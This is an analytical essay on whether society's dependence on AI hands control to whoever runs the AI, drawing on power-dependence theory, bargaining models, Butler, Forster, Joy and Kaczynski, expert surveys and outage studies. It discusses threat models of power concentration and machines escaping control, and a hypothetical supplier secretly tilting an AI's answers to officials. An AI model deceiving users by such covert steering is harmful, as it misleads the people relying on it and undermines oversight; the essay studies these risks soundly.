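# Does dependence on AI give control of society to whoever controls the AI?

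## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that once required human judgement, such as writing software, answering questions, sorting applications or advising officials. A few companies build the most capable systems, and most users reach them over the internet on terms the companies set. Some critics of this arrangement argue that once a society cannot do without these systems, the people who run them will in effect control that society.

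That fear bundles several claims together, and each of them could turn out false while the others stand. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Dependence: society comes to need AI systems that it could give up only at ruinous cost.
2. Leverage: whoever can withhold or steer what a society needs has leverage over that society.
3. Control: an identifiable few can withhold or steer the AI systems.
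4. Absence of checks: nothing else (law, rivals, the controllers' own need of other people) restrains those few.

Conclusion: those few control society.

The premises about dependence and control of the AI are factual claims about particular systems, and whether they are true may differ between a hospital's appointment software and an army's intelligence tools. The leverage premise is a general claim about power, which people could accept or reject without knowing anything about computers. Absence of checks is the hardest premise to establish, because one court that the controllers obey, or one rival that users can turn to, may be enough to make it false. All four premises could be true without anyone wanting control, so a company that set out only to sell a good product could end up in the position that the conclusion describes.

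In this argument, a controller is whoever can decide what an AI system does, whom it serves, and whether it runs. That may be a company, a government, or a few people within either. A government that can order a company to switch off a model is also a controller. A chief executive has less control if the board can dismiss them at short notice.

### Dependence, leverage and control of society

A party depends on another when it needs something from that party and could replace it or do without it only with great difficulty. Dependence comes in degrees, and heavy use is weak evidence of it. The degree depends on what the user would still have if the supply stopped, such as another supplier, an older method, or staff who remember how to do the work. A translation agency that runs everything through one AI system but employs people who know the languages would struggle for a month or so without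 it. A tax office that dismissed its assessors ten years ago and kept no paper procedures might be unable to collect taxes. The dependence premise is that a whole society depends on AI about as heavily as that tax office does, so a long list of companies that would lose money without AI does not establish it.

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold or change what another party needs. The argument covers two ways of doing this, cut-offs and steering. A cut-off withdraws access to an AI system from some or all of its users. Steering changes what the system says or does while people go on using it. A controller might also use steering to shape users' decisions without making a threat, because users can't refuse a change they don't notice.

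Control of society is the ability to decide what a society does on many matters, even when people resist. Leverage over one matter is not enough. A supplier that can double its price because its customers have no alternative has leverage over their budgets, but it can't necessarily choose their judges or rewrite their divorce law.

People can also hand over decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on risks to civilisation, points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, rules and authority of whoever decides for them, as shareholders do with managers. But it adds that each act of delegation could be reasonable by itself while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The paper also represents human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong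 and effective agency), and concedes that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. The argument about AI controllers is entirely about that distribution. A society in which forty people direct every important AI system and everyone else obeys might still score well on such a scale, because humans would be in charge.

Under these definitions, the four premises together imply only that the few have leverage that nothing restrains. Control of society also requires that the leverage extend across many matters and that the threat behind it be strong enough to overcome people who refuse. A threat to withdraw something indispensable may well meet both conditions, since a society facing ruin might concede almost anything. But it may not if the controllers would ruin themselves by carrying it out. The premises rule out that possibility only if "nothing restrains them" is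 read very broadly.

### How much the conclusion claims

People who say that AI companies will "control society" can mean things of very different size.

The weakest kind of control is a veto on some matters. Suppose a legislature plans a tax on data centres, the company that runs the country's benefits system says it would leave if the tax passed, and the legislature drops the tax. The company has blocked one decision that would have hurt it, but the country still governs itself on schools, policing and foreign policy.

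A larger claim is that whoever controls the AI would influence most matters. Ministers, judges and editors might all consult the same two or three AI systems, so that the choices built into those systems would tilt decisions on nearly every subject. The controllers would still lose some arguments, and a determined government could overrule them, but their preferences would carry weight even on matters where they had not sought influence.

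The argument's full conclusion is that the AI's controllers rule over all matters. They would decide what the society does whatever anyone else wants, including who holds office and whether any law to restrain them can pass. Only this clearly meets the definition of control of society, though influence over most matters comes close if it survives resistance. Blocking one bill shows that a company holds a veto, but is poor evidence that it rules. Evidence that no company rules a country also leaves open whether companies hold vetoes there.

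The link between dependence and control can also be tight or loose. "Dependence implies control" is a universal claim, and a single society that depends heavily on a supplier without falling under that supplier's control refutes it. "Dependence makes control more likely" is a comparison of probabilities:

P(control | dependence) > P(control | no dependence).

A single counterexample doesn't refute the claim that dependence on AI makes it more likely that whoever controls the AI will control society. Testing the claim would require comparing dependent societies with otherwise similar ones that are less dependent. The claim may also be true even if such control remains improbable, since a rise from one chance in a thousand to one in a hundred is a tenfold increase. Whether that increase justifies precautions depends on how bad the outcome would be and how burdensome the precautions would be.

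The four premises sit between these two readings, because they do not derive control from dependence alone. They derive it from dependence together with three further conditions, none of which is certain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it. All four then hold together with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An argument whose every step looks probable can thus leave its conclusion more doubtful than not, and still leave it probable enough to deserve attention. (The few might also gain control by some other route, such as a military coup, so 41% would not be the total chance of their ruling.)

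### Early statements, from Butler to Joy

The fear that machines will master people is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) described a country whose people had destroyed their machines after a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving and would come to master those who tended them. In a later preface, Butler recalled that the part he wrote first was an article, "Darwin among the Machines", published under the name Cellarius in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler's fear was of rule by the machines themselves, not by an owner who rules through them.

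Forster (1909) came closer to the modern argument in *The Machine Stops*, a story about people who live alone in identical underground rooms and receive everything from a single worldwide Machine. The story contains several of the argument's premises. The inhabitants praise the Machine because it feeds, clothes and houses them and carries all their conversation. They lose their fallback when the authorities abolish the respirators that let people breathe on the earth's surface, and only a few lecturers object. Dissenters are cut off from the Machine through "Homelessness", expulsion to the surface, which the inhabitants understand as death. The inhabitants also lack a check on the authorities. When the music deteriorates, the main character, Vashti, threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she must submit her complaint through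 the committee whose repairs it concerns.

Yet nobody in Forster's story controls society. The Central Committee announces changes that it did not cause, and no one alive understands the Machine as a whole. When the beds fail to appear, the cause is a breakdown in the equipment that mends the Machine, but a crowd wrongly suspects that somebody is trying to make himself king. The society fully satisfies the dependence premise, and its officials can kill people by cutting them off from the Machine, but they cannot direct the society. That is a reason to treat the control premise separately from the dependence premise, and not to assume that someone must control a machine because society depends on it.

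Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known essay on the subject, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In it he reproduced a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the murders criminally insane but said he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

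Kaczynski assumed that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can, making human work unnecessary. He thought people might let the machines make the decisions without ever choosing to surrender power. They would accept one machine-made decision after another because the results were better, while society grew too complex for people to make the decisions needed to keep it running. The machines would then be in "effective control", since switching them off "would amount to suicide".

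Kaczynski also considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines. In that case, he wrote, ordinary people would control their own cars or personal computers, and a "tiny elite" would control the large systems, as it already did. But improved techniques would give the elite a firmer hold on everyone else, and it would no longer need their work. He imagined a ruthless elite that exterminates the rest of humanity, a humane one that reduces the birth rate until the others die out, and a soft-hearted one that keeps them comfortable but unfree, like domestic animals.

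This passage differs somewhat from the argument in the four premises, though readers can easily confuse the two. Kaczynski described ruinous dependence only in the scenario where machines make the decisions. The elite appears in the other scenario, where humans decide, and it is stronger because it no longer needs the masses. He gave no account of leverage, in which the masses obey because they need what the elite supplies. The modern argument combines the dependence from one scenario with the elite from the other, and it needs the leverage premise to connect them. Kaczynski also remarked that a tiny elite already controlled the large systems, which makes it harder to present such control as new.

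Joy worried more about destructive self-replication than about concentrated power. The Register, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), called self-replication his main concern and complained that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation instead. Joy feared engineered organisms and tiny robots that copy themselves, partly because individuals and small groups could build them with knowledge alone. His worry that too many people would hold dangerous power is close to the opposite of a worry about concentrated power.

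### Present-day statements

Recent surveys of AI risk usually treat dependence and concentrated power as separate risks. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI for mental work, as one risk to society and the control of AI by fewer and fewer actors as another. They note that such risks overlap. The argument in the four premises goes further by claiming that dependence is a source of concentrated power.

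*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes one anonymous expert's account of how dependence on AI could give its owners more influence. The study was a Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw one another's answers and could then revise their own. Asked about their greatest concerns, this expert imagined people delegating decisions and other key activities to the same AI tools, all owned by the top two AI companies. People would become worse at thinking critically, and the "de facto influence" of the tools' owners would grow. The expert thought these risks were likely to materialise within five years.

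The comment describes dependence on AI, a decline in the human skills people could fall back on, and a small, identifiable group of owners. It doesn't mention checks on the owners' power. It concludes only that they would gain influence and doesn't predict that they will rule. It is also one person's scenario, which the expert introduced with the word "imagine". Another participant in the same survey expected people to depend so critically on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off", which is almost Kaczynski's phrase. But this participant feared that the system would escape everyone's control.

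The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18% on average under existing practices, and at 11% if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns for 23.5% of them, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, but overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks in severity. The survey defined power centralisation as the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the inequality that results. A financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Because the definition did not include dependence, the 18% is not the probability that the argument is right.

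In *The Case Against AI Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Judy Estrin (2023), a former chief technology officer of the network company Cisco, wrote that a few technology leaders were determined to control society and faced "no checks on their power". She contrasted this with the early internet, when large and small companies, vendors and customers, and government and business shared power. Her opinion piece asserts the leaders' intentions more than it demonstrates them, though her argument doesn't need that claim. She urged people to slow the spread of AI through "acts of friction", by not giving in. This advice is hard to reconcile with the premise that society depends on AI, because it is useful only while people can still refuse AI without serious loss.

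The most familiar objection is that people already depend on governments, which could do ruinous harm to everyone by withholding courts, policing and money. A few identifiable people direct each government, yet in many countries citizens still vote them out of office. If people can depend on a government and keep that kind of freedom, anyone defending the argument has to show what makes dependence on AI different.

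## When dependence gives one party power over another

The leverage premise is that whoever can withhold or steer what a society needs has leverage over it. Sociologists and students of international politics have worked out when needing something from another party gives that party power. Their work supports the premise, but it makes leverage depend on what both sides would lose. A bakery needs flour, for example, but doesn't take orders from the mill, partly because other mills sell flour and partly because the mill needs bakeries. The work gives much less support to the step from leverage to control of society.

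### Emerson's account of power

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a paper that much later research builds on, defines power as a feature of the relation between two parties. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so calling someone powerful is meaningless until we know over whom. Emerson therefore objected to studies that rank the powerful people in a town, because they treat power as something a person has. A may have power over B for years without using it, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B doesn't want to do.

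He then defined dependence. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things that A provides, and falls as those things become easier to get elsewhere, counting the costs of going elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if he badly wants the house and no other bank will lend to him. Emerson left it to experiment to find out exactly how the two ingredients combine. His central claim equates power with dependence:

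P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Here P stands for power and D for dependence. Emerson offered the equation as a premise, and it is close to a definition, but it does rule out A gaining power over B by supplying something that B could easily buy elsewhere, however much of it B uses. Applied to AI, the equation implies that a supplier's power grows as people want more from its systems and shrinks as they gain other ways to get the same work done.

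Each party usually depends on the other, so Emerson wrote a second equation, in which B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's "power advantage", or net power, is A's power over B minus B's power over A. A company whose AI runs a country's tax collection has power over that country, but the country also has power over the company if it provides half of the company's revenue.

Two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other, though neither has a net advantage. Emerson contrasted two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the young men who murdered a boy in Chicago in 1924. Both relationships may be balanced, but people who need each other intensely can get each other to do things that casual friends would refuse. Similarly, a government and an AI company that can't do without each other may each win large concessions from the other, and those concessions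 may harm other people.

### How the weaker party can restore the balance

Emerson thought lopsided relations were unstable because a party that uses its advantage gives the other a reason to change the relation. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger party provides, or find it elsewhere. It can make the stronger party want more of what it offers in return, which Emerson thought groups usually do by conferring status, since they give up little by doing so. Or it can take away the stronger party's alternatives, typically by joining with others in the same position, as workers do when they form a union.

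A society that depends on a dominant AI supplier could use versions of all these remedies. It could use AI less, bring in a second supplier, or offer contracts and honours that the supplier's managers would hate to lose. Its users could also bargain as a bloc, perhaps through their government. Emerson didn't claim the weaker party always succeeds, and he thought only the details of a case could show which remedy people would use.

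He distinguished all these remedies from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values until the demands stop hurting. His examples include the painless, submissive loss of freedom among people of low caste. Cost reduction leaves the imbalance as it was, and the next demand may be for something different. If a society stopped minding what its AI supplier asked for, it would look content, but the supplier would have as much power over it as before. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the supplier lacks leverage.

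### Bargaining in the laboratory

Karen Cook and Emerson tested the theory in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), an experiment in which people bargained from fixed positions in a small network. Everyone had the same number of partners in both the balanced and unbalanced networks. All trades were equally valuable in the balanced network, but in the unbalanced one, trades with the person at the centre were worth more than the alternatives. People at the edge could do without the central person, but only by accepting less valuable trades.

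The results matched the theory's predictions. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), reports that the gap between what the central person and the others earned became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. People in strong positions used their power even though they did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them. Concern for fairness and the commitments people formed to particular partners limited how far they used it.

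An AI company could likewise have leverage that it never sought or measured. It might not use all of it, out of fairness or loyalty to longtime customers, but the restraint people show when bargaining in a laboratory is weak evidence of how companies with investors to satisfy would behave.

In a later experiment, Cook and Gillmore (1984) gave two weak participants the chance to combine against a stronger one. Neuhofer and colleagues report that weak participants combined more often when the imbalance was severe, and that coalitions split the profits almost equally with the strong participant.

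Most of the experiments in the review allowed each participant only one trade per round, which limits what they can show about AI. A person who failed to reach a deal with the central trader might be left out, and so had reason to offer better terms. An AI supplier can serve millions of customers at once, so customers need not outbid one another unless computing capacity runs short. The experiments are also a better guide to who gains than to how much they gain. When Willer and Emanuelson (2008) tested ten theories of exchange against one another, the version that Cook and a colleague had developed from Emerson's work came ninth.

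### Being hurt and being unable to adapt

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye applied similar reasoning to states in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), and divided dependence into two parts. Sensitivity is how much an outside change hurts a country before the country alters its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. In their example, two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable.

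Suppose two cities use the same AI system to dispatch ambulances, and it stops working one morning. The first day is equally terrible in both. One city still has dispatchers who can go back to telephones and maps by the evening. The other let its dispatchers go years ago and would need a year to train new ones. A supplier that threatened a long cut-off would therefore have far more leverage over the second city.

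For that reason, vulnerability is usually the better measure of leverage, and it depends on what fallback is available. Sensitivity still matters when harm comes faster than anyone can adapt. If an army loses its targeting system during a battle, a replacement that will be ready in six months comes too late to help.

### What a supplier could charge

Suppose a society produces goods worth 100 a year with AI. Without AI, it would produce 40 a year once it had adapted as well as it could, and this is its fallback. A single supplier controls the AI, can run it at no cost, and earns nothing without a deal. The society bargains as one body. Both sides know all the numbers and believe that without a deal there will be no AI.

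A deal creates a gain of 100 − 40 = 60. If the two sides split this gain equally, a common assumption when neither is the more patient or skilful bargainer, the supplier gets 30. The society keeps 70, which is its fallback of 40 plus its half of the gain.

The equal split is an assumption. A supplier that could make one final offer might get nearly 60, and a society that could do the same might pay almost nothing. But the supplier cannot get more than 60, however well it bargains, because above that price the society would be better off with its fallback.

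If the fallback then falls from 40 to 0 because skilled workers retire and nobody maintains the old methods, the gain from a deal rises to 100, and an equal split gives the supplier 50. The AI is no better and total output is still 100, but the supplier collects 20 more a year because the society can no longer work without the AI.

Now suppose the society's fallback is 40 again, but the supplier would lose 20 without a deal, perhaps because it would still owe debt payments on idle data centres. Without a deal, the two sides would have a total of 40 − 20 = 20. A deal produces 100, so they gain 80 and each gets half of that. The supplier ends up with −20 + 40 = 20, and the society with 40 + 40 = 80.

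One formula covers these three cases:

payment = ½ × (society's loss from a breakdown − supplier's loss from a breakdown)

The supplier's loss here excludes the payment, because the two sides are bargaining over it. With the numbers above, the formula gives payments of ½ × (60 − 0) = 30, ½ × (100 − 0) = 50 and ½ × (60 − 20) = 20. If these losses are a fair measure of dependence, the payment is half of what Emerson called the power advantage. A supplier that would lose 60 in a breakdown would get nothing for its AI, even though the society would lose more than half its output without the AI.

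### Adding a second supplier

Suppose a second, independent supplier appears, and either supplier could serve the whole society alone. The suppliers again lose nothing if bargaining breaks down. Each supplier's share now depends on how the three parties divide the gain.

The Shapley value gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. A supplier adds 60, by raising output from 40 to 100, only if it joins after the society and before its rival. If it joins before the society, nobody is there to use its AI yet, and if it joins after its rival, the society can get AI without it. A supplier therefore adds 60 in only one of the six orders, so each supplier gets 60 ÷ 6 = 10 and the society keeps the remaining 80.

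Suppliers get less under price competition than under the Shapley value. If the two services are identical and cost nothing to run, and the society can switch freely between them, each supplier gains by charging slightly less than the other until the price reaches zero and the society keeps the whole 100. The Shapley value is based on what a supplier would add on average, whereas under price competition a supplier earns nothing because its rival could do the same work. Real prices could be well above both results if switching were expensive or the suppliers avoided undercutting each other.

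Finally, suppose both suppliers are under one authority, such as a common owner or a government that can order both to stop. The society can no longer switch between them, so its only fallback is again the 40 it can produce without AI. The gain from a deal is 60, and the two suppliers together get 30, the same as the single supplier got. Having many AI companies therefore doesn't show that a society has alternatives. Someone would also have to check that no single person or office can stop them all.

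### From a price to control of society

All these figures measure the size of a concession, which doesn't have to be money. Instead of taking 30 in money, the supplier could ask for a repealed law or a friendly regulator, provided that the society would mind this no more than paying 30. Emerson likewise declined to confine power to one area of life, and remarked that a person who depends on someone for love and respect might follow them into crime.

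But in the example this leverage has a limit, and demands on different matters all count toward it. If the society would lose 60 a year without AI, it will refuse a package of demands that it minds more than that loss, even if it might have accepted each demand by itself. Letting the fallback decay raises the limit to 100 but doesn't remove it. A population that values self-government above its income may also refuse terms that this calculation implies it should accept.

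Emerson doubted that anyone has power general enough to control society. He wrote that "generalized power", taken literally to mean power unconnected to specific relations, "is probably meaningless". He allowed that power might extend across a limited set of relations, but said that anyone who claims this has to show where the limits are. In one of his examples, a university dean can force a lecturer to hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty back the demand. If the dean used threats to make the same lecturer polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

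An AI supplier that moved from raising its price to choosing judges might provoke the same reaction, because customers who had complained separately about the bill would now share a grievance. But the analogy is imperfect, because a faculty can do without a particular dean, while users who unite against their only supplier still have no other source of AI. Uniting helps them mainly if it lets them impose a loss on the supplier, for instance through fines or the seizure of its data centres.

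A supplier would also have to get people to obey. Threatening to switch off a country's AI is a clumsy way to settle a planning dispute in one town. A supplier that wanted to decide many such matters would need to threaten particular offices or people and know whether they had complied. The bargaining example, with one society, one bargain and one payment, includes none of this.

### Why the supplier may not carry out its threat

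The example also assumes that both sides expect a breakdown if they can't agree, which a society may doubt. Suppose a breakdown would cost the supplier 20 and the society pays 20 a year. The supplier now demands 35 and threatens to switch the AI off otherwise. If the society refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, the supplier goes from +20 to −20, a loss of 40, and the society also loses 40. Once the society has refused, the supplier does better by continuing to supply at the old price, so a society that knows this may refuse to pay more.

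A threat to cut off service is easier to believe when the supplier would lose less by carrying it out, as when the cut-off lasts a day or affects a single ministry. A supplier with many other customers may accept a loss in one country so that customers elsewhere believe its threats. A government that orders a company to cut off foreign users doesn't itself lose the fees, so its threat may be more believable than the company's own.

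A stronger party does not always threaten more. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*, a study of firms trading in a simulated distribution channel, found that plain demands and appeals to norms became more common as a firm's power advantage grew, while threats and punishments did not increase as predicted. This is weak evidence about nations, but a supplier whose customers know how much they need it may only have to ask, in which case counting its threats would understate its leverage.

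### Why repeated threats drive customers away

With one supplier that loses nothing in a breakdown, the society's income is 50 plus half its fallback. Raising the fallback from 40 to 80 would raise that income from 70 to 90. The society would therefore gain from building the better fallback if it cost less than 20 a year, even if the society never had to use it. That was true before anyone made a threat, but governments often put off such spending. Each threat gives them a reason to stop putting it off, because they then fear an actual cut-off as well as wanting the extra income.

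In discussing American economic pressure, The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* likewise argues that countries that can't leave US networks in the short term have a growing incentive to leave in the longer run. But that incentive doesn't protect them immediately. If a replacement takes five years to build, the supplier can make many demands in the meantime.

A patient supplier could keep its service cheap and make no threats while the old skills fade, then raise its price once the society's fallback has fallen from 40 to 0. A supplier that simply wanted happy customers would behave the same way during those early years, so we can't infer from a supplier's good conduct then what it would do later.

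### Why steering needs no threat

A controller can avoid bargaining altogether by steering the AI system. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to shortlist ways of financing pensions, and the supplier has adjusted the system so that it rarely suggests a tax on technology companies. The supplier has made no demand, so its power would not be visible under Emerson's definition, in which power shows only when a demand meets resistance. The worked example can't measure this power either, because neither side is threatening to walk away.

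Strictly, this is influence and not leverage, so the premise needs widening to cover it.

Dependence also makes steering easier, though in a different way from the bargaining example. The more decisions pass through a system, the more of them its controller can bias. A ministry's own pension experts, whom it would need if the AI stopped, are also the people most likely to notice that the AI has left out an option. When they leave, the ministry becomes easier both to threaten and to mislead. An independently controlled second system would help with both problems, because officials could compare its answers with those of the first.

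A supplier could influence more decisions by tilting its AI's answers than by threatening to cut off supply, but it would influence each one less reliably. Ministers can ignore advice, and customers who catch a supplier tilting answers have the same reason to leave as customers who are threatened. Tilting answers works best on people who have no firm view. A legislature that has already decided to tax technology companies won't abandon the plan because the AI's shortlist of options omits it. To stop the tax, the supplier would have to threaten the legislature openly or change enough minds to alter its majority.

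## How far society could do without a given AI system today

Whether the dependence premise is true today depends on how much AI a society would lose. It might lose one model, such as one version of ChatGPT. It might also lose every model from one supplier, every model from one country's suppliers, or AI altogether. A firm that loses one model can switch to its supplier's others, but a country that loses AI altogether has to rely on its people and older methods.

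These levels matter because a controller gains leverage only from a loss it can cause. A single company can withdraw its own models but not its competitors'.

### Why heavy use is not dependence

Many people use AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release in November 2022. The Decoder reported that 64% of workers surveyed in a 2025 Danish study had used chatbots at work, and that the share was 83% in companies that encouraged it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, its programming tool.

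But these figures don't show what people would lose without AI. Chatbots saved the Danish workers only 2.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Ivanova (2025) reported in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’* that the effect on their pay and hours was negligible.

The Danish study came out before coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, became common. Programmers may have more to lose now, but counting their changes to code would overstate the loss. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of "commits" (saved changes to code) by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. If these developers lost the tools and returned to their earlier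 pace, commits would fall by 64% but releases by only 23%.

Averages can hide severe dependence in a few places. Even if the average saving across a workforce is only 3%, one hospital or benefits office may be unable to function without its AI system, and a survey of ordinary workers would not reveal this dependence.

### Replacing a model or a supplier

Customers already lose individual models fairly often, because AI companies release new models and retire old ones every few months. Several companies have held the lead since 2023. Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable in June 2026. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), an article on the news site IO+, predicted little immediate economic harm because the models were so new that probably no European company had built its business around them.

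Because the leading model changes often, a customer who has to give up the best one may not be behind for long. A firm that switches still has to rewrite its instructions to the model and test the replacement on its own cases, and a bank or hospital may also need someone to approve the result. An individual can switch in minutes. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues went from ChatGPT to Grok, a rival chatbot, when she wanted another perspective.

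Some large firms already spread their work among several AI suppliers. The business magazine Raconteur reported in *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as well as several American and European ones. Renault has worked with models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. These companies can afford to maintain several systems, so they are weak evidence that a dental practice or a town council could do the same.

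### A ban and some outages

The best-known test of a sudden cut-off began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the block in late April. Several economists then compared Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with programmers in other European countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2023) found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, software releases by GitHub users who listed an organisation on their profile fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which replaced that paper a year later, covered more than 36,000 users. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of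 experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days, possibly because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. It found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. This need not contradict the other study, which covered only the first four working days, because a delay in planning or learning may take weeks to affect finished code.

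Even the larger estimate is modest, and the ban was a mild test. Programmers could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and they could reach ChatGPT through software that hid their location. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it.

Outages give evidence of how much people rely on an AI system. Researchers at Singapore Management University (SMU) studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, according to *Generative AI and the stock market*, a newsletter article from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Share trading fell by roughly 10% while ChatGPT was down. SMU compared this with an earlier finding that trading falls by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity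 customers. However, eight outages is a small sample, and an investor who trades two hours late may have lost nothing.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a much larger record of 5,868 incidents in 2025 and 2026 at 30 providers of AI and related computing services. He compared disruptions with the activity of people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records the release of new programs and the trades that existing ones make, so Wu could examine the two separately.

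After an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level that day. It was at 66% two days later and back to normal or slightly above three days later. The loss over the four days was about 15%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31%. The same accounts' releases of unrelated programs didn't clearly fall, which makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation.

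During the outages, programs that were already running kept exploiting price differences at 99% of their usual rate. They decide in milliseconds, so they can't use a language model that takes several seconds to answer. (Another kind of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, did fall during outages, but Wu could not determine why.) The outages therefore seem to have delayed the writing of new software without affecting existing software. But an outage would disrupt a firm whose customer service calls an AI model for every enquiry.

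Wu's paper is a single-author preprint about an unusual line of work, and the blockchain doesn't show who uses which AI tool. But if his reading is right, many programmers waited for their usual AI supplier even when its competitors were working.

That may be because programmers expected the system back by the evening. In Keohane and Nye's terms, short outages measure sensitivity much better than vulnerability. If a supplier left for good, the first day might look the same, but programmers would have a strong reason to spend the second setting up a replacement. We therefore can't infer from a one-day loss of a third what a supplier could extract by threatening to leave permanently.

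Wu's figures also give a rough idea of how much a second supplier would help. Over 22 months, disruptions that affected developers for between an hour and a day added up to about 840 hours at Anthropic and 890 at OpenAI, or around 5% of the time for each. If the two failed independently, both would be disrupted at once about 0.3% of the time. In practice they may share a weakness. Where companies gave a cause, 27% of disruptions came from a cloud provider the AI company relied on, though most reports gave no cause.

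### Losing one country's suppliers

A second supplier is little help if one government can block both. For example, an American export ban could quickly cut a German firm off from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nobody has yet observed a rich country losing all its foreign AI, so the evidence is indirect. Raconteur reported that the European Union has estimated that it relies on providers from outside the bloc for "over 80%" of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That figure covers far more than AI, and it measures where Europeans buy, not what they would lose if they had to buy elsewhere. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told the magazine that firms choose American services for their better scale, performance, maturity and speed. Her explanation suggests that the alternatives are worse, but it doesn't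 show that switching to them would be ruinous.

If a given AI system became unavailable, society could fall back on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the parameters of many versions. A government can block later versions, but it can't easily recall a copy that a firm has already downloaded.

Open models are a better fallback the less they lag behind the best closed models. If the lag is a year, a firm that switched would return to roughly the AI it could have bought twelve months earlier, when it was presumably managing. It would lose more if it had since built something that only the newer models can run. The same lag therefore does more harm as firms hand over harder work to AI.

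The largest open-weight models also need racks of specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity, and a country that moved to them all at once would need enough of both for all its users. Some European arrangements only partly solve this problem. For example, the French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May to provide a "sovereign cloud in Germany". A government that had the model files but rented its computers from a foreign company would depend on that company instead of the AI supplier.

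Dependence on a country's suppliers as a group looks more serious than dependence on any one company, because moving an account to another firm might take days or months, whereas building data centres takes years.

### Working with no AI at all

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, came across this kind of dependence while trying to measure something else. It paid 57 experienced programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task they submitted whether they could use AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

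On the tasks they did submit, AI made less difference. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study needed about 18% less time with AI, and newcomers 4% less, with margins of error that included no saving. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the tasks left out are the ones where AI helps most. These developers had typically been programming for ten years and could presumably still do most of the work without AI. But they depend on it for tasks that would otherwise take ten times as long, even if they could do those tasks themselves.

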